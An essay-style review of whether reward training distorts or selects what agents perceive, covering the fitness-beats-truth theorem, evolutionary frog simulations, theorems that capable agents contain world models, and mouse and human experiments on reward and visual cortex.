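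An agent using the "truth" strategy works out the most probable cause of each sensation and picks the sensation whose most probable cause has the highest payoff. An agent using the "fitness-only" strategy averages the payoff over every possible cause of each sensation, weighted by its probability, and picks the sensation with the highest average. Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods and two sensations, such as two smells.

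| Food | Share of all food | Payoff | Chance of smell A | Chance of smell B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Smell A most probably comes from food 2, which is worth 4, and smell B from food 3, which is worth 3. The truth strategy compares these two values and chooses A, which yields 5 on average. The fitness-only strategy chooses B, which yields 6.6 on average because one in five B smells comes from the food worth 20.

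The fitness-only strategy picks the highest average payoff by definition, so the truth strategy can't make a better choice, though it can make the same one. Prakash and colleagues estimated how often the two coincide. They concluded that, across all possible payoffs and frequencies, the probability that the fitness-only strategy drives the truth strategy to extinction is at least

$$\frac{n-3}{n-1}$$

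where $n$ is the number of different sensations. This is one third for 4 sensations, 0.8 for 11 and 0.98 for 101.

The theorem is weaker evidence against accurate perception than its name suggests. Both animals have the same senses and receive the same smells, and they differ only in what they do next. In an artificial agent, they would be two policies that share an encoder. The losing animal also discards most of what it knows by treating the most probable food as certain. An animal that represented all the probabilities would have a more accurate picture of the world and would make the same choices as the fitness-only animal, which needs those probabilities to calculate its averages.

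The estimate of how often the two strategies agree is also questionable. It treats the options they choose as unrelated, although both choices depend on the same payoffs and probabilities, and it allows payoffs to differ arbitrarily between similar states. If payoffs change gradually from state to state and the senses are precise, the payoff in the most probable state is close to the expected payoff, so the two strategies will usually agree.

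### Many goals and one way of seeing

The frog's two-colour vision is a better argument for Hoffman, because in that case the perception itself differs. Berke and colleagues object that an animal has many goals but sees in much the same way whichever one it is pursuing. Their frog also eats fly larvae, which are best in fresh water. Suppose a pool's value for feeding falls steadily from 10 at level 1 to 0 at level 11. For the frog that sees both extremes as red, red and green pools are now worth 5 each on average, so colour doesn't help it find food. The frog that sees the lower levels as red gets an average of 8 by choosing red.

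Adding a second goal does not always reverse the result. Over one egg-laying and one meal, the frog that groups by value still gets more, 22.6 to the other frog's 19. If food counts three times as much, the other frog gets more, 35 to 32.6. Hoffman and Singh acknowledged that animals may have several goals but saw no principled reason for this to favour accurate perception, and they left the question open until someone modelled it.

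Berke and colleagues simulated the evolution of perception. Each simulation started with 1,000 agents that saw each of 11 resource levels as one of two colours, assigned at random. In each generation, an agent made 100 choices, each among 2 to 11 levels. Every choice had a payoff function drawn from a fixed pool, and the agent knew which one applied. It could use that knowledge to decide which colour to prefer, but it couldn't change the colour it saw for each level. Agents then reproduced in proportion to their total payoff, and each level's colour had a 0.1% chance of switching in the offspring.

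Berke and colleagues called perception accurate, or veridical, if each colour covered an unbroken range of levels. They excluded payoff functions that only rise or only fall with the level, since those would trivially favour accurate perception. After 1,500 generations, accurate perception was the most common kind in 8% of simulations with one payoff function, 12% with five, more than half with 200 and 97% with 2,000.

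How much the goals differed mattered, as well as how many there were. In simulations with two payoff functions, accurate perception won about 10% of the time when the functions were nearly identical, 91% of the time when they overlapped by half, and every time when they overlapped by a tenth.

"Accurate" is a very weak standard here, since most of the winning agents could tell only the lower half of the range from the upper half. The result also depends on perception staying the same when the goal changes. If it could change, a frog could see one set of colours when laying eggs and another when hungry. Berke and colleagues think human perception is mostly fixed in this way, though they acknowledge this is controversial. For instance, in one well-known experiment, a heavy backpack seemed to make hills look steeper, but the effect vanished when experimenters gave people another reason for wearing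 the backpack.

Designers can choose whether an artificial agent's goal affects how it represents a scene. An encoder that receives the current goal as an input could represent the same scene differently for each goal. Dreamer 4 instead prevents information about the task from changing the rest of its model.

Berke and colleagues note that goals must also greatly outnumber the dimensions along which the agent can perceive. Otherwise, each dimension could just measure how useful things are for one goal. Large networks may often fail to meet this condition. The Atari network, for example, had 256 units for a single game, so it had plenty of room for such measures.

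### Recovering a world model from choices

The idea that success requires a model of the world predates both sides of this debate. The good regulator theorem, published by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby in 1970, is famous for the conclusion that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain why it proves much less. Under strong assumptions, the theorem shows that an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a fixed rule from states to actions. This rule then counts as a model, even if it gives the same action in every state. For example, if keeping a valve shut always gives the steadiest water level, a controller that always keeps it shut would count as a model of the water supply.

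Richens and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring a world model to give, to within a known error, the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. They proved that anyone can recover such a model from the choices of an agent that is competent at enough multi-step goals.

The proof assumes a world with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the transition probabilities don't change over time and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state, and its policy is deterministic. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, $n$. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$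 is its failure rate.

To extract the model, an experimenter offers the agent choices between two incompatible outcomes. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a hatch with probability 0.3. The experimenter gives a robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- turn left, then pull the lever ten times and have the hatch open at most $r$ times
- turn right, then pull the lever ten times and have the hatch open more than $r$ times

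The robot can't influence how often the hatch opens, so its only real choice is which way to turn. At $r=2$, "at most" is 38% likely, so a perfectly competent robot turns right. At $r=3$, "at most" is 65% likely, so it turns left. The experimenter can infer from this switch alone that the hatch opens with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.35. With 100 pulls, the switch comes at $r=30$, which narrows the range to about 0.296 to 0.306. The experimenter needs only the robot's first move for each goal, not its weights or activity, and can repeat the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome.

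An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a true probability of 0.3 and a failure rate of 0.1, this limit is 0.22 at depth 11, 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. At depth 101, raising the failure rate to 0.5 increases the limit only to 0.09. An agent that often fails can therefore still reveal an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

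The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If an accident happens once in a hundred attempts, the limit on the error at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 is 0.015. This is larger than the true probability of 0.01, so the agent might have learned nothing about the accident.

A short-sighted agent, which has to achieve every goal in the next step, doesn't need an accurate model of its environment. It only has to know which action is most likely to achieve the goal. It makes no difference whether that action works 30% of the time or 90%, as long as the others work less often. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind can reveal nothing useful about these probabilities.

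They also tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents were competent on average but failed completely at some goals at every depth, so they didn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. In this small world, the model recovered from them was still accurate on average, and its error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as the theorem would predict.

The theorem is less relevant to perception than to knowledge because it assumes that the agent already sees the full state, which an encoder would have to work out. It also shows only that the policy as a whole contains the probabilities, which could be stored in the weights that turn representations into actions. Richens and colleagues say that their proof doesn't show whether the agent uses its model to plan.

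Still, the result is consistent with value equivalence, in which only the true model works for a large enough set of purposes. It is also consistent with the narrowness of MuZero's model, since MuZero had only one goal in each game.

### Chance, hidden facts and memory

Two later papers relax these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything, and reduces the number of goals the agent must be able to achieve. For agents that choose partly at random, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. A robot that tossed a coin to decide which way to turn would fail half the time even if it knew nothing about the hatch.

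Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only that agents do well on average over a set of tests, and addresses more directly what they must represent. In each test, the agent bets on whether something will happen after a given series of actions. Its regret is the fraction of the best possible chance of success that it loses. If $w$ is the probability that the agent makes the worse bet, and $m$ is how far the event's probability is from one half, then

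$$\text{regret} = w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the agent bets against it a tenth of the time. It wins 74% of its bets instead of 80%, so its regret is 0.075. Low regret therefore means that the agent rarely makes the wrong bet, except where the odds are nearly even and the choice hardly matters.

Nayebi uses this relation to show when an agent needs memory. Suppose the hatch now looks the same whether someone locked or unlocked it earlier. If pulling the lever opens it 80% of the time when it is unlocked and 20% when it is locked, the best bets in the two cases are opposite. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases has to make the same bet, so its average regret is at least 0.375. An agent with lower regret must therefore remember something about the lock.

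These bets don't require the agent to know exact probabilities. It should bet on an event with a 60% chance and on one with a 90% chance, so it could represent both the same way. To recover the probabilities, Nayebi has the agent choose between the event and lotteries with different chances of winning. An agent that prefers the event to a 55% lottery but not to a 65% lottery shows that it puts the event's chance between 55% and 65%.

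So agents have to represent only the distinctions that their tasks test, and only as precisely as the tasks require. If the hatch is always unlocked in the tests, an agent that always bets that it will open does as well as one that understands the lock. The good regulator theorem has the same weakness, which Nayebi avoids by requiring tests in which each bet is sometimes clearly right.

Nayebi also proves that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests and remember nothing unnecessary, their memories must make the same distinctions. The agents may still encode those distinctions differently. For example, one agent's encoder might consistently swap left and right.

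### When capacity is scarce

Goals determine which distinctions are useful, but an agent may not have room for all of them. Jacob Cannell, who disagreed with Byrnes about wishful perception, has argued that scarce capacity favours features specific to the task. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, makes this idea precise. It calculates the smallest amount of information that keeps the average cost of errors within a given limit. Chris Sims has applied it to human perception, and Tim Genewein and colleagues have used a similar trade-off to study decisions under limited resources. One simple version chooses the encoder that maximises

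$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \lambda\, I(W;X)$$

where $U$ is the payoff, $I(W;X)$ is the information that the representation $X$ holds about the world $W$, and $\lambda$ is the price of one bit.

Suppose, for example, that the frog can use extra resources to see a third colour, so that low, middle and high salinity each look different. The table gives the average payoffs when eggs and food count equally and the frog can always find a pool of the colour it wants.

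| What the frog distinguishes | Bits | Eggs | Food | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lower half, upper half | 0.99 | 11 | 8 | 19 |
| middle, both extremes together | 0.99 | 17.6 | 5 | 22.6 |
| low, middle, high | 1.54 | 17.6 | 9 | 26.6 |

The third colour removes the conflict between the two goals. It adds 4 to the total payoff and uses about 0.55 bits more than grouping the extremes together, so it is worth having if each extra bit reduces the payoff by less than about 7.3. If the reduction is larger, the frog should go back to grouping the extremes together, as Cannell's claim would predict. If the frog only laid eggs, the third colour would add nothing to the payoff, so spare capacity allows accurate perception but doesn't make it worthwhile without a goal that benefits from it.

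Scarce capacity can also make selection hard to distinguish from distortion. Suppose an animal loses 1 unit of reward by fleeing and 100 by failing to flee from a predator. It should flee from any shape with more than a 1% chance of being a predator. If its encoder can send only one bit, the best signal is an alarm for every such shape, although most of them may be harmless. The animal isn't misled if it takes the alarm to mean "worth fleeing from". But if it also used the alarm to count nearby predators, it would count far too many.

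Philosophers have proposed clearer cases of useful distortion. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) mentions Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that registers a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away, and survives better as a result. The distortion helps if the animal's rule for when to flee is fixed. If the animal can learn a different rule, it can see the distance accurately, flee at 30 feet just as safely, and still use the accurate distance for other tasks, such as judging a jump. The commenter also cites work by Adrienne Prettyman on real cases in which systematic errors in human spatial vision help people tell things apart.

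### Vision trained for survival

In *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024) trained agents whose only goal was to stay alive. Each agent moved through a simulated field, looking for food. Its satiety, a number from 0 to 100, fell steadily, and the agent died when it reached 0. The reward at each moment was the agent's current satiety. The simulation computed satiety, so the agent couldn't raise it by mistaking poison for food.

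Ten kinds of object changed the agent's satiety by between −25 and +50. In the simplest version of the task, red apples were nourishing and blue ones poisonous. In the other versions, the objects were striped patterns, handwritten digits or photographs from ten categories, such as animals and vehicles. The encoder had layers modelled on the path from a mammal's retina to its visual cortex, and was trained together with the policy using reward.

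How much vision the agents needed depended on what they had to tell apart. Agents whose networks could compute only linear functions survived fairly well on apples but poorly on everything else. With photographs, agents needed a recurrent network's memory to live much longer than a few hundred frames, and a larger vision model then helped them live considerably longer. On the apple and pattern tasks, agents without memory tended to do better with smaller vision models. These results fit the idea that extra detail is worth encoding only when the task uses it.

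The agents also learned how good or bad objects were when they could see the differences. All red apples looked alike, so the agents couldn't choose the more nourishing ones. With most of the patterns, they could tell how nourishing or poisonous an object was, and they sought the best food and avoided the worst poison most strongly.

Memory mattered, as one would expect from Nayebi's theorem. Among agents that didn't receive their satiety as an input, satiety predicted the value estimates of those with memory but not of those without it. The agents with memory had evidently learned to keep track of their satiety, which affected their future reward. The value estimates of agents without memory or a satiety input depended mainly on how soon they would next eat.

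These experiments show that reward can train an encoder to make fine visual distinctions, but they don't settle the disagreement between Hoffman and his critics. Sokoloski and colleagues measured which foods the agents picked up and what their value estimates depended on. They didn't measure whether the encoder kept any information about an object besides its food value. An encoder that reduced every photograph to a single number for nourishment could have produced the same choices. Freezing the encoder, changing which foods were nourishing, and measuring how quickly the agents adapted would help show whether it had kept more. In a poster with the same title as the paper, Sokoloski and Berens list as future work the related question of how an encoder trades off reconstructing the whole image against keeping the information needed for the task.

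For an agent selected only for success, the following effects can be expected.

| Condition | Expected effect on what the agent represents | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| One goal, few perceptual categories | Groups things by value, even when they are otherwise very different | Evolutionary simulations |
| Many dissimilar goals, perception that can't change with them | Keeps the true order of things, at least coarsely | Evolutionary simulations |
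| As many perceptual dimensions as goals, or more | May measure usefulness separately for each goal | Argument, untested |
| Goals that end with the next step | Needs to know the best action, not the probabilities | Proof |
| Long goals and a moderate failure rate | Must know the probabilities of common events, but perhaps not of rare ones | Proof and a small experiment |
| Hidden facts that change the right choice | Must remember those facts | Proof, and agents that tracked their own satiety |
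| Distinctions that no goal tests | Has no need to represent them | Proof |
| Scarce capacity | Keeps the distinctions worth most to its goals and may reduce probabilities to alarms | Rate-distortion theory |
| Ample capacity and visually complex tasks | Makes finer distinctions where they bring more reward | Agents trained for survival |

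## Does reward shape perception in animal brains?

Byrnes's worry about wishful perception applies better to animals than to Atari agents, because much of an animal's reward is internal. If he is right that prediction trains the senses, an animal's visual system should learn much the same things with or without reward.

### Learning without water

Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, tested this in mice that ran on a floating ball while screens around them showed a virtual corridor. The walls had one of two natural textures, such as leaves or circles. A sound played at a random point in each corridor. After the sound, one group of mice could get water in the leaf corridor but not in the other. After about two weeks, these mice licked in anticipation mainly in the leaf corridor. A second group ran through the same corridors for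 a similar time and heard the same sound, but never got water there.

Zhong and colleagues recorded between about 20,000 and 90,000 neurons at once in each session. The recordings covered the primary visual cortex, or V1, which is the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, and the higher visual areas around it. For each neuron, they measured how well its activity distinguished the two corridors:

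$$d' = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{(\sigma_1 + \sigma_2)/2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the neuron's average activity in a corridor and $\sigma$ is how much that activity varied. A neuron counted as selective if $d'$ was at least 0.3 in either direction. For example, a neuron that averaged 5 among leaves and 4 among circles, with a $\sigma$ of 2 in both, would have a $d'$ of 0.5 and count as selective.

After training, many more neurons were selective in the medial visual areas, which lie towards the midline of the brain. This happened in both the four rewarded mice and the nine unrewarded mice in the main comparison. It didn't happen in three mice that had run through virtual corridors with striped walls, so the cause was exposure to the textures, not just running in virtual reality. The number of selective neurons in V1 hardly changed in either main group.

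The unrewarded mice also learned a finer distinction. Zhong and colleagues added a second pattern, taken from the same photograph of leaves, that never brought water. The rewarded mice licked for it at first and later stopped. Over the same period, neurons in the medial areas came to distinguish the two leaf patterns in both the rewarded and the unrewarded mice. Neither pattern brought water to the unrewarded mice, so learning only to estimate returns would not have required a network to separate them.

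Reward did add a signal in the anterior (front) visual areas. In the rewarded mice only, some neurons there became active in the leaf corridor and went quiet when the water arrived. Their activity began to rise seconds before the first lick and fell after the sound, just as licking increased, so it seems to have reflected expectation of water rather than licking.

When the second leaf pattern was new, these neurons were more active on runs where the mouse licked for it than on runs where the mouse didn't. The leaf-selective neurons in the medial areas showed no such difference, so wrongly expecting water didn't detectably distort how those areas represented the leaves. Byrnes would predict this, but the comparison used four mice and could easily have missed a small effect.

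If exposure alone improves perception, it should also make a later task easier to learn. Zhong and colleagues gave 11 new mice ten days in the textured corridors without water rewards, 7 others ten days in striped corridors, and 5 no exposure to virtual corridors. All the mice then trained for five days on a simpler version of the task. On the first day that they had to lick to get water, only the mice that already knew the textures learned to tell the corridors apart. By the fifth day, all three groups were doing well, so exposure to the textures had mainly made learning faster.

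These results are good evidence that reward isn't necessary for much of what the visual cortex learns. They are weaker evidence that reward adds nothing, because the groups were small and the textures were simple and filled whole corridors. Reward might matter more for a subtle detail that an animal would otherwise ignore. All the mice were also adults with developed visual systems. The second group got no water, but running or seeing something new may itself be rewarding to a mouse.

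Artificial networks give some indirect support. Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, compared the responses of many networks with those of mouse neurons. AlexNet, an image-recognition network, scored 41% at predicting the neurons' responses when it had learned to tell individual images apart without labels, and 37% when it had learned from category labels. But this comparison didn't include learning from reward, and Lindsay and colleagues had found that their reward-trained network was the best overall match for mouse visual cortex, so such comparisons don't settle which signal trains the mouse.

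### Reward signals in primary visual cortex

Several experiments have found activity related to reward even in V1. In 2013, Stănişor and colleagues reported that the reward value of what a monkey was looking at predicted the activity of its V1 neurons. That year, Chubykin and colleagues also reported that some V1 activity in rats marked when the rats expected water.

Reward signals also appear outside V1. Souza, Vieira and colleagues (2026), in *Reward coding across mouse visual cortical areas*, analysed 54,039 cells from six visual areas in mice that earned water by noticing when an image changed. About a fifth of the cells changed their firing around the time of the reward, and about two thirds of those fired less. Water usually came within 10 milliseconds of a lick, so responses to the water are hard to separate from responses to licking. Most of these cells responded differently when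 the mouse licked without getting water, but what the mouse saw after licking also differed.

A neuron can respond to reward without being trained to obtain it, and Byrnes gives two other explanations for the V1 findings. The first is attention. Someone who loves finding pennies will look more intently at a penny than at a nickel, and attention changes activity throughout the visual cortex. Stănişor and colleagues' data fit this account, because the neurons most affected by reward value were also the ones most affected by attention. Coubard (2014) drew a similar conclusion in *A unified signal of attentional control* and suggested that the signal comes from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

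The review *The role of prefrontal catecholamines in attention and working memory* (2014) explains that the usual experiments can hardly separate the effects of attention from those of reward. To study reward, experimenters show an animal two stimuli and vary which one brings more reward. To study attention, they cue the animal to watch one of the two and reward it mostly or only for responding to that one. In both cases, a neuron might respond more strongly to the more rewarded stimulus because of its value or because the animal is attending to it.

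Some evidence is harder to explain by attention. Attention normally strengthens responses in V4, a higher visual area in monkeys, but *Reward-Related Suppression of Neural Activity in Macaque Visual Area V4* (2020) reports that reward was associated with weaker responses. The monkeys had to judge which way a pattern was moving and then look at one of two targets, whose colours showed how much a correct choice would earn. Attention could still be responsible, because a monkey might have attended more to a valuable target and less to the pattern. A more direct challenge is that pairing a stimulus with reward can improve perception of it even when the subject isn't attending to it, as Arsenault, Nelissen and colleagues (2013) point out in *Dopaminergic reward signals selectively decrease fMRI activity in primate visual cortex*.

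### Learning faster or learning something else

Byrnes's second explanation is that reward affects how fast the visual cortex learns. He thinks that acetylcholine, a chemical that neurons release, sets the learning rate, and that the brain raises the rate when something important happens. When Chubykin and colleagues changed how many licks a rat needed for water, the V1 signal moved to the new time, unless they had blocked acetylcholine in V1. According to the review *Contributions of cortical feedback to sensory processing in primary visual cortex* (2014), acetylcholine affected the learning of new reward times but not the expression of times the rat already knew. A change in learning rate would have this effect.

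It makes a large difference whether reward changes the learning rate or the direction of learning. Let $x$ be some feature of a scene, $\hat{x}$ the visual system's estimate of it, $\eta$ the learning rate and $r$ the reward. If reward only speeds up predictive learning, the estimate changes by

$$\Delta\hat{x} = \eta\,(1 + |r|)\,(x - \hat{x})$$

which is zero only when $\hat{x} = x$. Reward makes the estimate accurate sooner. If reward instead pushes the estimate towards a more pleasant value with strength $\beta$, the change is

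$$\Delta\hat{x} = \eta\,(x - \hat{x}) + \beta r$$

and the estimate settles at $x + \beta r/\eta$. With $x = 0.5$, $r = 1$ and $\beta/\eta = 0.2$, it settles at 0.7, however long the animal goes on looking. A variable learning rate isn't perfectly neutral either. If $x$ varies, rewarded occasions count for more, as though the animal had seen them more often, so reward can bias the average in the same way as it does through an agent's data.

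Punishment helps distinguish the two. A learning rate should rise after anything important, good or bad, whereas a signal that trains neurons to get more reward should move in opposite directions after reward and punishment. Hegedüs, Sviatkó and colleagues (2022) found in *Cholinergic activity reflects reward expectations and predicts behavioral responses* that acetylcholine neurons in mice became more active after both, and that surprising rewards had a larger effect than expected ones. This is roughly what Byrnes's account requires.

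*Visual Cues Predictive of Behaviorally Neutral Outcomes Evoke Persistent but Not Interval Timing Activity in V1* (2021) is harder to reconcile with the idea that acetylcholine only sets the learning rate. It reports that a cue for a neutral event made V1 neurons stay active without marking when the event would come, and that unpleasant events suppressed this lasting activity. If the idea were right, V1 should learn the timing of an unpleasant event about as readily as the timing of water. Differences in attention might explain why it doesn't, but then the learning rate isn't the whole explanation.

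Henschke, Dylda and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Association Enhances Stimulus-Specific Representations in Primary Visual Cortex*, also found a larger role for reward in V1 than Zhong and colleagues did. They showed mice a single striped pattern for 15 minutes a day over five days, with nine mice in each group. The number of V1 neurons selective for the pattern rose when the mice earned water while seeing it. Without water, the number stayed the same when the pattern appeared in a virtual corridor and fell when it moved across a screen at constant speed.

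Two findings suggest that reward wasn't making these mice see what they wanted to see. First, the number of selective neurons also grew when water came at random. No response led to more water than another, so a signal that trains neurons to bring about reward would have had little to reinforce, but a higher learning rate would still have strengthened the representation of whatever was on the walls. Second, V1 became better at distinguishing two patterns when both brought the same reward, which we wouldn't expect if it grouped things by value.

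Zhong and colleagues saw no comparable growth in V1, even in rewarded mice, and the reason remains unclear. Their mice had to discriminate between two complex textures, while Henschke and colleagues' mice saw one simple pattern repeatedly. Training both groups on the same images, with and without water rewards, would show whether the images or the methods caused the difference.

A classic finding about learning suggests another experiment. *Where learning paths meet* (Ferrari, de Lange and Akrami, 2026) explains that once an animal knows that a sound predicts food, it usually learns little about a light that comes on with the sound, because the food is no longer a surprise. Without a reward, adding a new cue can instead increase learning about it. So an experimenter could show mice a new texture while playing a sound that already predicts water. The visual cortex should learn little about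 the texture if it is trained by errors in predicting reward, but should learn it anyway if it is trained by errors in predicting images.

An even more direct test would be to decode a mouse's visual activity as it watched the screen and give it water whenever the activity looked like a response to circles, whatever was on the screen. This would be an animal version of rewarding an encoder for a "good" representation. If the mouse's visual cortex began to respond to leaves as though they were circles, and kept doing so after the water stopped, reward would have distorted its perception.

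### An exception for recognising objects

Byrnes makes an exception for the inferotemporal cortex, a higher visual area that recognises objects. In *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, he says he was surprised to learn that this area has complete loops through the basal ganglia, deep brain structures central to reinforcement learning. He had associated such loops with choosing what to do or think, and recognising an object shouldn't involve choosing what it is.

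Byrnes's explanation is that the inferotemporal cortex helps choose which object to attend to. Suppose a lion is hiding in long grass and the inferotemporal cortex makes its outline stand out. The sight is frightening, so the parts of the brain that make plans receive less dopamine, a chemical that in this account signals whether to repeat what has just happened. But making the lion stand out was useful, so the inferotemporal cortex should receive more. Byrnes cites evidence that dopamine in the part of the basal ganglia connected to this area does rise after bad events.

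A brain area rewarded for every lion it finds could get more reward by finding lions that aren't there, which is the opposite error to wishful seeing. Byrnes expects a different part of the brain to judge whether an object really is dangerous or exciting, and to get better at this by practising on doubtful cases. He has since written that practically all the neuroanatomy in the essay is at least partly wrong, though he mostly stands by its reasons for giving different brain areas different rewards. The exception is therefore more useful as an example of how reward could train perception safely than as an established fact about the brain.

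### Similar trees

Reward may have a stronger effect on how people judge similarity. Moneta, Doeller and colleagues (2025), in *Reward morphs non-spatial cognitive maps in humans*, showed 74 people pictures of trees that varied in number of leaves and fruits. Each tree is a point on a flat map, with leaves on one axis and fruits on the other. In each trial, people saw a target tree and chose which of two other trees was more like it.

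Participants took this test before and after they learned by trial and error which trees earned a reward. The valuable trees were in the top left of the map for one group and in the bottom right for the other. Everyone saw trees from all parts of the map equally often, so the effect of reward couldn't have come from seeing the valuable trees more often.

After learning, each group was 3 to 4 percentage points more accurate in its own rewarded area, with no significant improvement elsewhere. In neighbouring areas, people became biased towards the tree that lay in the direction of the reward. If two trees differed equally from the target, the one nearer the valuable trees now seemed more similar to it.

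Moneta and colleagues explain both effects by a gravity-like pull towards reward. Place cells in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, each respond to one part of a map. In their simulation, these parts shifted towards the reward, so more cells covered the rewarded area and fewer covered its surroundings. Finer discrimination near the reward would count as selection, whereas making equal differences look unequal would count as distortion.

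However, people had just spent two sessions choosing the more valuable of two trees, and some may have kept choosing in that direction out of habit. This could explain the bias without any change in how the trees looked, though it explains the greater accuracy less well. Brain scans of 38 participants partly supported the gravity account. People whose hippocampal activity rose more in response to trees in the rewarded area also improved more there, but activity did not rise significantly across the whole group. Results from the visual cortex were mixed.

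### Two images competing to be seen

Binocular rivalry offers more direct evidence that reward affects perception. When each eye sees a different image, a person sees the two images in alternation rather than a blend. In *The Evaluative Mind* (2023), the philosopher Julia Haas reviews experiments in which people tended to see images associated with reward first or for longer. When one image was associated with punishment, the other tended to dominate.

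People in such an experiment might report the rewarded image more often without actually seeing it more. Marx and Einhäuser (2015), whose work Haas cites, therefore showed people stripes that drifted one way in one eye and the opposite way in the other. The eyes involuntarily follow whichever stripes a person currently sees, so the experimenters could track perception without asking. People still saw the rewarded stripes more of the time, even when a demanding task controlled which stripes they attended to.

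This is good evidence that reward affects what people see as well as what they say. The effect is selection rather than distortion, because both images were in front of them. Distortion would have meant seeing the rewarded stripes when neither eye was receiving them. The experiment also doesn't show that reward trained the visual system, since the effect may last only as long as the reward is on offer.

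Haas treats rivalry as one example of how the mind constantly selects what to perceive, attend to, remember and do. Haas argues that it selects by assessing the options as better or worse. This is the weaker of two theses Haas discusses, and in it evaluation adds to ordinary thinking rather than replacing it. The stronger thesis is that evaluation is the basis of all perception and thought. Haas doesn't accept it, partly because no amount of evidence could rule out an exception and partly because evolution is unlikely to have produced such a tidy mind.

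Haas's weaker thesis is compatible with Byrnes's view, because reward could determine which of two competing images an animal sees while prediction trains the visual system that represents both. Haas says that enough cases of selection without evaluation would count against the thesis. The medial neurons that came to distinguish leaves from circles without water rewards are not clearly such a case, because this learning may have depended on what the mice attended to, and Haas would expect evaluation to affect attention.

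### A cortex that learns both ways

In *A Computational Model of Representation Learning in the Brain Cortex*, Granato, Cartoni and colleagues (2021) propose that reward and exposure both train the higher visual areas directly. They point out that dopamine reaches these areas as well as those that control movement. To test whether combining the two kinds of training would be useful, they built a network that sorted 64 images of simple shapes by colour, shape or size.

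The network's first layer, which represents early vision, learned to encode the images before the task began. Its second layer learned during the task, changing each connection by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \lambda\,\epsilon\,\bigl(\langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{model}}\bigr) + (1-\lambda)\,\alpha\,(r - \bar{r})(y_j - p_j)\,x_i$$

The first term, from a method called Contrastive Divergence, improves the network's ability to reconstruct its input. It compares how often an input $v_i$ and a unit $h_j$ are active together when the network receives a real image and when it receives its own reconstruction. The second term is REINFORCE, applied to perception instead of action. In this term, $r$ is the reward, $\bar{r}$ is the expected reward, $p_j$ is the probability that unit $j$ becomes active, and $y_j$ is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The learning rates are $\epsilon$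 and $\alpha$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose a unit with a 30% chance of becoming active does so, and the network receives a reward of 1 when it expected 0.6. For an active input, the second term is then proportional to $0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.28$, so the unit becomes more likely to respond to that image in future. This term does not depend on whether the response is accurate, so it is the kind of signal that Byrnes wants to keep out of low-level vision.

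The table gives the average reward at the end of training, where 1 is perfect, for a second layer with 10 or 50 units.

| Weight on reconstruction, $\lambda$ | 10 units | 50 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no reward) | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 0 (reward only) | 0.90 | 0.93 |

A mixture did best in both cases, although the margins were small with 50 units. The small network gained more from reward because it had no capacity to spare for irrelevant features. When it sorted by shape, it scored 0.75 without reward and 0.95 with the best mixture. Networks that learned without reward improved fastest at first, much like the mice that already knew the corridors, but the small ones finished with the lowest scores. The two terms can differ greatly in size, so the weights in the table don't show each term's share of influence.

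Granato and colleagues also had the networks redraw the images from their representations. With a strong reward signal, a network that sorted by colour drew coloured blobs with no clear shape, and one that sorted by shape drew standard shapes without the original colour or size. The networks kept mainly the feature they sorted by, and they lost more information about the images as the weight on reward increased.

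The model shows that a direct reward signal can improve perception, but not that the cortex uses one. It also doesn't cover the case that worries Byrnes, because the network's reward is external.

### From early vision to the hippocampus

How much reward matters seems to depend on the stage of processing. The best evidence for learning without reward comes from the medial visual areas of mice. In V1, attention and a variable learning rate can explain much of reward's effect, though perhaps not all of it. Reward has a clearer role in the anterior visual areas, where neurons learn to predict it, and probably in the maps that people use to judge similarity.

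Ferrari and colleagues suggest why different stages might learn differently. Early sensory areas each handle one sense over short stretches of time, so they can learn simple regularities from exposure alone. The hippocampus combines several senses over longer periods and can represent more complex relationships, which regions further forward in the brain then use to make decisions.

But a brain area that reward affects can also learn how the world is organised without reward. Reward seems to reshape the hippocampus in people, yet Ferrari and colleagues describe an experiment in which disrupting the hippocampus impaired mice's ability to learn sequences of sounds, although the mice had no task and received no reward.

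## What does reinforcement learning change inside a large pretrained model?

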